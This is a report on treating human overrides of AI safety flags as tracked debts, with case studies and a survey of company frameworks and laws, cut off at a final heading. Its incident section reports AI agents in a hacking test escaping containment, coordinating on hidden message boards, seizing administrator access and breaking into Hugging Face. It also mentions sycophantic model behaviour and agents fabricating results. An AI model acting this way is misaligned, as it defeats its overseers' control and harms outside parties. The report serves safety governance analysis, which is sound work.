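# Treating human overrides of AI safety flags as debts to be repaid

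## What it means to override a safety flag and to owe something for it

An override of an AI safety warning is a human decision to go ahead with an AI system, or with some use of it, despite a sign that it may be unsafe. For example, a monitoring tool raises an alert during a test run, and an engineer reads it, judges the risk tolerable and lets the run continue. Unless a rule requires it, nobody has to find out why the alert fired or fix the cause, and if the run finishes without trouble, nobody has much reason to think about the alert again.

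Under one proposal, an engineer who overrides a safety flag, or the engineer's employer, would then owe a review or a repair, with a named owner and a deadline, roughly as a borrower owes money. Hardly anyone has written about such debts for AI. The vocabulary comes from software engineering and quality management. Most of the evidence on whether such obligations work comes from fields like spaceflight, aviation, nuclear power and medicine, whose experience applies only partly to AI.

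### Flags and overrides

A safety flag is a warning that an AI system or its use may be unsafe. It can be a test result over a threshold, a monitoring alert, an objection from a tester or employee, or an automated warning to a user. Its source affects how easily anyone can attach a debt to the flag.

A test result is a flag when a model scores above a limit the developer has set, say on how much it may help a novice with a dangerous laboratory procedure. Because the limit was written down before the result came in, it is hard to deny afterwards that there was a flag. Monitoring alerts come from software that checks a system while it runs. They can arrive in large numbers, many of them false, and a person may spend only seconds on each. An objection from a colleague usually has no number attached, and a manager can honestly be unsure whether it was a warning or a difference of opinion. Somebody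 has to settle that before anyone can owe anything for overriding the objection.

Debts for overrides are harder to assign when automated warnings go to users. *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* (Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser, 2018) describes drone-control software required to warn the user when planned flight routes overlap. A user who flies the routes anyway has overridden a flag but cannot repair the software, and the same is true of most people who click past a warning in an AI product. Any debt for the underlying fault would have to fall on the developer, who may not know about the override.

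An override is a human decision to go ahead despite a safety flag, without first removing its cause. Three other things look much like an override from outside. One is the correction of a false alarm, as when an engineer finds that the monitoring tool misread a log file and nothing unsafe happened. The engineer then owes nothing, except perhaps a note to whoever maintains the tool. But a person who wants to go ahead also has a reason to conclude that the alarm was false, and that reason gets stronger once overrides create a debt.

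An engineer who never sees the alert hasn't decided anything, and so hasn't overridden it. The run still continues, but the remedy is to change how the tool delivers its alerts.

The developer might also change the rule that produced the flag, for instance by raising the limit on a test from 20 per cent to 30. Later scores between the two figures then pass without a flag, so there is nothing to override. The old limit may well have been wrong, but anyone who judges safety by counting overrides will see an improvement either way. Changing the rules is therefore an obvious way around a scheme that treats only overrides as debts.

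It can be hard to tell whether a real case counts as an override. In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI saw an AI agent reaching the internet in ways the company did not allow. By July 4, sustained agent activity had caused an outage on an internal software server. The security team blocked a known route to higher access privileges and removed exposed credentials, and the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The company made repairs before restarting, so its response to the outage was not an override. Its response to what the team saw in May is harder to classify. By the company's own account, staff did not yet understand what the internet access meant for containment, so they could hardly have decided to go ahead despite the warning. A rule that attaches debts only to knowing overrides could miss a case like this.

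### Where the debt metaphor comes from

The metaphor, which programmers now call technical debt, goes back to a short conference report on financial software. Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, described how a small team developed a program for managing cash securities from a working prototype, rewriting the mature parts many times. Immature code may satisfy the customer, he wrote, but too much of it makes a program impossible to master. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds up the work if the team repays it promptly with a rewrite. If the team doesn't, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest", and enough debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

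Cunningham defended a kind of borrowing. He compared the traditional method, in which a team works out a program in detail before writing any of it, to paying in full up front, and he thought incremental growth was better in a competitive market. For safety flags, paying up front would mean stopping at every flag until someone has removed its cause. The alternative is to override the flag and take on an override debt, which is an obligation to carry out a review or mitigation, with an owner, a due date and a consequence if the owner misses it. An organisation would record, follow and close these debts in a list called an override register. The scheme assumes that some overrides are reasonable and focuses on repayment.

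| Part of the debt | In software, after Cunningham | For an override |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The rewrite that the code still needs | The review or repair that the override put off |
| Interest | Extra time spent on not-quite-right code | The risk that people run while the cause remains, and the rising cost of removing it |
| Due date | No fixed date, only "promptly" | A date that someone sets at the time of the override |
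| Default | Unpaid debt slows the work and may stop it | The date passes with the work undone, and a consequence follows, such as suspending the system |

The comparison with debt is weakest on interest. Fowler, in *Technical Debt*, warns that the metaphor often misleads even in software, because the dynamics do not match those of a loan. A team that neglects internal quality to ship sooner can lose the advantage within weeks, but it at least notices the lost time in its daily work. The interest on an override is partly a risk of harm, which may lead to no damage for a year and then a great deal in one afternoon, so a team carrying this debt may see no sign that interest is accruing.

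The burden of an override debt may also fall on someone other than the person who incurred it. *AI Debt*, an article on poor machine-written documents, uses the metaphor for the checking that accumulates when people produce such documents faster than they verify them. This debt has a principal, an interest rate and a debtor, but the burden often falls on someone else, such as a judge, teacher or reviewer. In many safety overrides, similarly, the engineer saves a day while the risk falls on users or the public, who did not agree to the debt and cannot demand repayment. Unlike a bank loan, an override debt has no natural creditor, so an organisation that wants repayment has to appoint one.

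Other writers use "debt" for much more than overrides. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies and identified 31 types of AI technical debt, which they linked to six safety hazards and twelve security vulnerabilities. Many of these debts go unnoticed until performance drops or something fails. Wallich and Douglas, who propose their own register, define AI safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps between an AI system's actual safety approach and the one it needs. Those gaps can grow without anyone seeing a warning. An override debt is narrower and in one respect easier to manage, because it starts with a decision by a particular person at a particular time, which the organisation can record immediately.

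### Safety debt in a drone project

The closest forerunner of the idea comes from the drone project. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser adapted Scrum, a method for building software in short cycles called sprints, to systems that can hurt people. They define safety debt as "unfulfilled safety obligations caused by prioritization decisions" that get a working release out quickly "without satisfying its safety requirements".

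Their software was to control up to 50 drones at once, and a safety requirement was that the drones always stay at least three metres apart. The team had simultaneous flight working in early sprints, but reliable collision avoidance took much longer. To let field tests continue, the team adopted a temporary rule that flight routes must not overlap. This rule was a compensating measure, a temporary protection that must stay in place as long as a requirement is unmet, and it did not cancel the debt. The paper argues that a system is fully safe only when the team has implemented all its safety requirements, and that teams should track the unfulfilled ones so that everyone can identify them after each sprint. A "Safety Master" leads the review at the end of the sprint and has the last word on whether the product is safe to release.

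A second debt came from a crash during a test. A new operator took manual control of a drone with the throttle fully down, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. Manual takeover had worked on numerous earlier flights. The team recorded the hazard and added a requirement that a drone hover in place at the moment of handover, but this conflicted with an existing requirement that the operator be able to take control immediately. The team had no perfect solution, so it relied on operator training for the time being and kept looking for a more robust fix.

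The paper's definition already includes much of what makes up an override debt: a known shortfall, an interim protection, a person in charge and a record that stays open. However, it includes no due date and no penalty for missing one. The paper's debts arise from the order in which the team chose to build things, which need not involve anyone setting aside a warning. The paper also offers little evidence that tracking works. It reports a trial over three sprints on the team's own project and acknowledges that a full evaluation would need a different project. The example applies to AI best where the flag concerns something measurable. Anyone can check whether two drones stay three metres apart. It is much harder to say when a team has repaid a debt that began with a language model behaving deceptively in a test, because the team may not know what caused the behaviour.

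### Permits, concessions and accepted risks

Quality management already has terms for approved departures from requirements. The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, a vocabulary standard, distinguishes two by their timing. A deviation permit, granted before a product or service exists, is "permission to depart from the originally specified requirements", as quoted in ERA's *Deviation permit*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways. ERA's *Concession* defines a concession, which is granted afterwards, as permission to use or release a product or service that does not meet its requirements. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced the 2015 edition in May 2026 and modified some definitions, so the current wording may differ.

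A company that decides in advance to run a new model for two weeks without a monitor that its own rules require is giving itself a deviation permit. If it tests a finished model, finds the score over the limit and releases the model anyway, it is granting a concession. Most overrides are closer to concessions, since a flag usually concerns something that already exists. But an override that lets a system keep running also permits future operation, so the limits on a deviation permit become useful. Under the ISO notes, both kinds of permission generally cover a limited quantity or period and a specific use. For an AI system, the limits might be thirty days, company staff only, and no internet access.

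A permit with an expiry date is somewhat like a debt, because when it runs out, the departure has to stop or someone has to ask again. But neither definition requires anyone to find the cause or fix it in the meantime, a duty that an override debt would add.

Risk acceptance works in the opposite direction. It is a signed decision to live with a known risk, made by a named person with the authority to do so, and after it the organisation may owe nothing more. SAFECode's *Practical Security Stories and Security Tasks for Agile Development Environments* (2012), a guide from a software-industry group, covers "security debt" and residual risk acceptance under adjoining headings, and the two are easy to confuse in practice. If a review is enough to discharge an override debt, and the reviewer may end it by accepting the risk, then every debt can be closed with the fault still in place. Some faults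 are impractical to fix, and open acceptance by a senior person may then be the best result available. But a count of closed debts is, on its own, a poor measure of how many faults the organisation has removed.

### What the disagreement is about

The proposal mostly responds to a worry about override creep, in which people override safety flags more often or more lightly over time. A single override may do no harm, but a team that once held a meeting over each alert may come to dismiss alerts in batches.

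Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term, from her study of NASA, for the process by which departures from a safety norm come to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong. It differs from override creep, which is a change in what people do rather than in what they believe. Creep can begin under deadline pressure while everyone involved still considers each override an exception, but after normalization they no longer do.

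Supporters of override debts think that tracking an obligation for every override would check both tendencies, because someone would have to revisit each decision after the pressure to make it had passed. Critics expect nearly the opposite, that a form, a signature and a register entry would make an override look like approved procedure and people would grow more comfortable with it. A third camp would track only serious overrides and forbid some altogether, arguing that a register full of trivial entries draws attention away from the dangerous ones.

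Much of this depends on whether people override less often, or more carefully, when they know they will have to answer for it, and on whether organisations meet the obligations they record on time. A register could deter careless overrides while unmet obligations from the remaining ones accumulate.

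## Safety warnings that AI companies set aside

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in May and June. Few public cases show in as much detail how people at an AI company responded to safety flags. Most of the detail comes from a technical report OpenAI published on August 26, so it is the company's own account of its decisions, although OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings.

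### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model, which the company did not intend to release, carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

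| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Reached the internet without permission and left notes for one another on an internal software server | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the server and scanned the internal network, which set off a monitoring alert | Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
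| July 4–6 | Used the server so heavily that it failed | After a second alert, responders discovered the administrator access, took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found |
| July 7 | | Restarted the cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 8–10 | Reached the internet again through a different weakness and set up a new message board | Unaware |
| July 11–13 | Compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Unaware |
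| July 19–21 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems, which set off another alert | Stopped the tests, found evidence on July 20 linking the agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and disclosed it on July 21 |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. At OpenAI's request, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the week of July 7 to 13. They identified 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages on the board, and 700 of those agents took part in the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On July 19, agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool, as Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before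 its agents broke out*. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

The June 27 decision fits the definition of an override better than anything else in the sequence. A monitoring tool raised the flag, and the people who investigated found that agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. OpenAI has not published their reasons or said who made the final decision, and its account mentions no review or repair that was owed afterward. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that without the reasoning, this was "not the full report we need".

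The staff may have thought they were dismissing a false alarm, since a hacking test naturally sets off hacking alerts and a network scan could have looked like part of the test. But they had also found a shared message board, which was not part of the test. Over the following week the agents increased their control over the server, and responders discovered the administrator access only after the server failed. On July 19, by contrast, responders began stopping test runs within six hours of the alert.

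It is unclear whether the late-May sighting counts as an override. Mowshowitz concludes that the team "decided not to interfere, not to halt work" and did not tell anyone higher up, which would be an override. But OpenAI writes only that the team observed the activity, so the team may have noticed something odd without ever making a decision about it.

The restart on July 7 went wrong for another reason. On-call responders had connected the June alert to a message board. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know in early July that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. The repairs closed the routes by which agents had taken over the server, but nobody had dealt with separate agents working together. By July 8 the agents had a new board. The earlier warning about the board never reached the leaders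 who handled the July response, so they did not override it.

Stopping the run on June 27 probably would not have prevented the intrusion. In July the agents used a weakness that OpenAI did not yet know about, and the research model had trained during weeks when agents could reach both the message board and the internet. A review of why agents were communicating, finished before July 7, might have done more by persuading leaders to delay the restart. OpenAI admits only that, in hindsight, it could have reacted sooner to some of the early signs.

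OpenAI learned late of its own part in the break-in. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI plans four changes to how it handles incidents. It will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, and at what level of severity. It will introduce a protocol for how staff pass on what employees notice or monitoring tools detect. It will also specify which teams must join a response, and who has authority to pause activity, isolate systems or approve a restart.

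Under such rules, senior staff would presumably have learned of the message board in June, and perhaps in May. But the four changes mainly help warnings reach the right people, and none specifies what staff owe after they decide that a run can continue.

A separate part of the plan, on training, contains the closest thing to an override debt. OpenAI intends to sort misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers want, by severity. Some problems will call for immediate containment, some for mitigation during training and some for mitigation before the next run. The last group resembles a debt with a due date, but OpenAI has not specified who must fix these problems or what happens if the next run starts before they are fixed.

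### The employees' emails

The New York Times reported on September 29, 2026, that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the intrusion to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing (the report also appeared in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees told the newspaper that no additional security protocols followed.

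The reporters saw the messages, so there is good evidence for the warning. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the two anonymous employees. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the report, includes the company's reply. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said that OpenAI takes every safety report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising hazards, and acts at once when outside researchers report vulnerabilities. He added that the company needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its development work. But several outside researchers told the Times that the company had at first disregarded their reports.

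Pusateri did not dispute the emails in the reply 杨 reports. If the Times described the emails correctly, the executives knowingly overrode a safety flag and gave the release schedule as their reason. The executives' names are not public. Employees said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made most day-to-day security decisions, but that does not establish who answered these emails.

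The employees had identified a real gap. OpenAI did not find out about the Hugging Face breach for a week, and it concluded in its technical report that guardrails it already used in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Better monitoring still might not have prevented the breach, because on June 27 the run continued even though the monitoring worked.

OpenAI staff had also raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and had taken them to top leaders and the board, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some staff came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The concerns were mostly about outsiders stealing the company's secrets, so they are only partly safety flags as this report uses the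 term.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to internal security, according to one source. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". The timing suggests that the intrusion prompted the reassignment more than the earlier complaints did, though the company may have had other reasons.

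### A model update that testers doubted

Some warnings are too vague to point to any particular repair. In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who try each new model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of those impressions alone, but decided to launch it, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

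The update reached all users by April 25. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Staff watched early usage and could see by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said that launching the update was "the wrong call".

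The company knowingly overrode the testers, since it had weighed their doubts before going ahead. But the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and the company's launch process had no test for sycophancy. If the company had recorded an obligation at the time, it might have been little more than to find out what was bothering the testers.

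The cause was not obvious even afterwards. OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes had combined badly, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also quotes one of the company's model designers, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

OpenAI has not described any follow-up that the testers' doubts required at launch. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the metrics look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. If it keeps that promise, people making launch decisions will have less freedom to override such doubts, and there should be fewer debts of this kind to record.

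### The Tumbler Ridge account

A flag may also concern the person using a system. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had been describing gun violence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the company banned the account for breaking its rules but did not refer the user to police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school.

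The Wall Street Journal found that about a dozen employees had discussed whether to alert the police. Summaries of its report differ on who decided against it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management, while Fortune (2026) attributes it to the employees and adds that the activity did not meet the company's criteria for an imminent threat.

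The lawsuits present a third version, reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the original decision. He said that the investigators report to him and denied that public relations played any role. OpenAI does agree that it detected the account, banned it and did not tell the police at the time.

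This was a partial override at most, because OpenAI banned the account but declined to refer the user to the police. A referral also has a drawback, since it exposes a user's private conversations to the police. None of these accounts of the case includes a date for reviewing it. The user opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the shooting.

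Later that February, OpenAI said that under its revised rules it would have sent the messages to police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April. British Columbia sued the company in September for failing to warn police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

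### Which warnings a register could have caught

An override register can only hold warnings that somebody has recognised and made a decision about. The June 27 alert qualifies, and if it had been entered with an owner and a due date, OpenAI might have kept the message board in mind when it restarted its evaluations ten days later. The executives' answer to the two emails would also qualify if the company counted staff objections as flags. But the register might not have changed much if it was run by people who reported to those executives, who could have extended the deadline or closed the entry.

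OpenAI could have recorded the GPT-4o decision just as easily, but the harm was apparent within two days of the full release. A review due in a month would have come too late, and only one due before launch could have protected users. At Tumbler Ridge, eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, enough time for several reviews. One of them might have led someone to reconsider the referral or look for a new account, although a banned user who returns under different details can be hard to recognise.

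A register would have helped less with the late-May sighting, at least if the team made no decision. There was no rule about whom to tell, and OpenAI's planned escalation protocol is meant to supply one. The July restart is a mixed case because the on-call staff knew about the message board but the leaders did not. If the June decision had been in a register that leaders had to check before any restart, they could have learned of the board without anyone remembering to mention it.

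### Why these cases show no rate

These cases came to light because something went wrong afterwards, or because employees or plaintiffs took their complaints to reporters and courts. Companies rarely disclose an override when nothing went wrong afterwards. OpenAI's on-call staff may have rightly let dozens of other runs continue after alerts that summer, and nobody outside the company would know. OpenAI also released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and in its account of the failed one it did not say how often testers had misgivings about the others. Hindsight also makes the flags look clearer than they were. A network scan during a hacking test is much more alarming to a reader who knows what happened to Hugging Face.

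Lists of incidents do not solve this problem. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents built by large AI companies escaped from tests, made up results or worked against what their users wanted, and it wants companies to track such incidents systematically. That would help the study of misbehaviour, but a list of incidents leaves out every override that did no harm and need not include what staff knew beforehand.

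All of the cases here come from OpenAI, but that is weak evidence that other companies override fewer warnings. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. To calculate any company's override rate, someone would need a record of all its safety flags, including those that came to nothing, and what people decided about each one.

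## What company policies and laws require after an override

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish rules for deciding whether a powerful AI model is safe enough to develop or release. The rules make it fairly clear who may go ahead despite a warning, but they give much less detail about what the company must do afterwards. None sets a deadline for removing the cause of the warning. Laws in California and the European Union now require written risk assessments and incident reports, but an override by itself rarely triggers a legal duty.

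### Anthropic's scheduled disclosures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Under the policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers of its models, the protections in place and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the remaining risk.

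Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting release or development plans, so they can go ahead over their colleagues' objections. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps oversee the company.

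They need permission first when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the risk other companies' systems already pose. In that case, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

The policy also requires Anthropic either to keep to the protections it has described in a Risk Report or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. Suppose it describes a monitoring tool and later switches the tool off for two weeks. If the gap is noteworthy, Anthropic generally has to disclose it in the next report and discuss what it meant for the overall risk. Anthropic must also consider whether certain decisions to start using a powerful model internally between reports still appear reasonable given what it has since learned.

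This is the closest thing to an override debt in the three company policies because it is a review with an approximate due date. But the company decides what counts as noteworthy, and the policy requires disclosure, not repair. Six months is also a long time to wait if a fault is already doing harm.

Anthropic staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The company must investigate promptly, document what it finds and update the board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. This channel has limited use against an override, because a chief executive who follows the procedure but rejects the experts' advice has not broken the policy. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but it does not judge the decisions themselves.

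Anthropic already keeps a public list of safety tasks with dates, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February 2026 it set a goal, due by January 1, 2027, of building an internal method for attacking its own safeguards at least as well as the participants in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on October 6. The company must disclose any goals it misses, although it describes the roadmap's goals as public goals and not hard commitments. An override register could look much the same, except that its entries would come from overrides instead of the company's own plans.

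### OpenAI's advisory group and its chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, makes a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff responsible for recommending safeguards. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI's chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, can approve or reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees those decisions.

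*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how binding the framework is. It sorts the framework's clauses by how strongly each pushes a particular person towards or away from an action. A clause can demand, request, encourage or merely allow an action, or it can discourage or refuse one, and only demands and refusals leave no room to do otherwise.

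Coggins and colleagues found no demands in the framework. The chief executive appoints the advisory group, decides what resources the safety work receives and can make decisions without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The researchers classed that last clause as a refusal because it prevents the group from blocking leadership. It was the only clause in their tables in either of the two strongest classes, and it protects the power to override. They also compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk and found that it did not prioritize evaluating 21 of them.

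Parts of the analysis are less convincing. The researchers doubt the framework partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but that is true of any company policy. They class the board's power to reverse a decision as a mere request, though the board could use it to stop a release. They also write that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board's safety committee. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that he was no longer a member and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, would chair it. The committee is therefore more independent than they suggest. Their main finding doesn't depend on these points, because the framework explicitly lets leadership reject the group's advice.

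OpenAI has not clearly answered that finding. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had begun rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face intrusion. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the existing thresholds when it rated a model Critical for the first time.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, commits the company to recording why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding. If OpenAI recorded, for instance, that a release was acceptable only while a certain filter kept working, a failure of the filter would be a reason to reopen the decision. But the company could justify the level of risk without answering each recommendation that leadership rejected. After a safety incident, the company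 investigates the root cause and works on longer-term solutions. It "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to deal with open action items. Those items would resemble override debts, but the retrospective is optional and the passage sets no deadline for them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) makes some overrides harder. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In June 2026, on-call staff were free to advise that a test run continue after an alert, but now the run should stop if they are in doubt.

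The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. A team that wants to continue can still dismiss an alert as false. The announcement mentions no later check on these dismissals. Reviewing a sample would show whether teams dismiss alerts too readily.

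### Google DeepMind's framework and how the three compare

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third edition, September 2025) relies on safety cases, which are written arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. Once a model reaches a capability level the framework defines as critical, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before the company releases the model. The company also aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. The framework has no separate procedure for overriding a safety recommendation. A governance body that disagreed with its technical staff would presumably just find the safety case adequate.

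| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may go ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must also approve in one situation | Chief executive or a delegate | A corporate governance body |
| Written reasons | Yes, for the overall decision | Yes, for accepting the risk; silent on reasons for rejecting advice | A safety case; silent on reasons for rejecting advice |
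| Who hears about it | Board and trust, promptly afterwards; the public, with redactions | A board committee has oversight | Governments in some cases, as an aim |
| Date for a review | Next Risk Report, within three to six months, for noteworthy deviations | Silent | Silent |
| Date for a repair | Silent | Silent | Silent |

### What the law adds

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, mainly California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework has some legal force because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

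However, a company can choose which of its documents the law will bind. OpenAI designates its governance framework as the one it publishes under SB 53 and uses the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The clause that lets leadership reject the advisory group's recommendations is in the *Preparedness Framework*. The governance framework also covers much smaller disasters. In it, severe harm can mean a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

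SB 53 contains one duty that resembles an override debt. Large developers must let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers internally and anonymously. The company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response, and tell its officers and directors about such reports at least every quarter. These duties apply whether or not a manager has decided to go ahead. The company doesn't have to fix anything, but it has to keep explaining itself to somebody who knows the problem well. If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had used such a channel, and the law had covered their jobs, OpenAI would have had to keep updating them after replying about release schedules.

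New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is broadly similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The EU code comes closer to governing the override itself. It is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The wording forbids the most serious kind of override, but the company makes the determination, so an executive who disagrees with a warning can find the risk acceptable and continue.

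The code does require the company to defend that finding in a report to the European Commission's AI Office, and to update the report if something materially undermines the justification. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report at least every six months. A regulator could therefore ask why a known problem was still there half a year later, although the code sets no deadline for removing it.

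The AI Act's rules on human oversight concern people overriding an AI system, not a warning about one. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act requires a design that lets a person disregard or reverse the system's output, or stop the system. A less prominent duty in the same law is more relevant. An employer with reason to think that such a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. This duty is stricter than a debt because the employer may not keep using the system in the meantime.

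| Law or code | Status | What starts the clock | What is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | A critical safety incident | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | An employee's internal report | Monthly updates to the employee |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | A safety incident | A report within 72 hours |
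| EU code of practice | Voluntary; the Commission has had power to enforce the underlying duties since August 2, 2026 | A serious incident | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final one within 60 days of resolving it |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Original start date August 2, 2026; in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 for most uses | A serious incident | A report within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and for damage to critical infrastructure |

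Most of these deadlines are counted from an incident, and the definitions of an incident mostly involve actual harm. California's definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An engineer who dismisses a correct warning will usually have nothing to report if no harm follows. An override register would record these cases, which regulators currently have little chance of learning about.

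### Changing the rule instead

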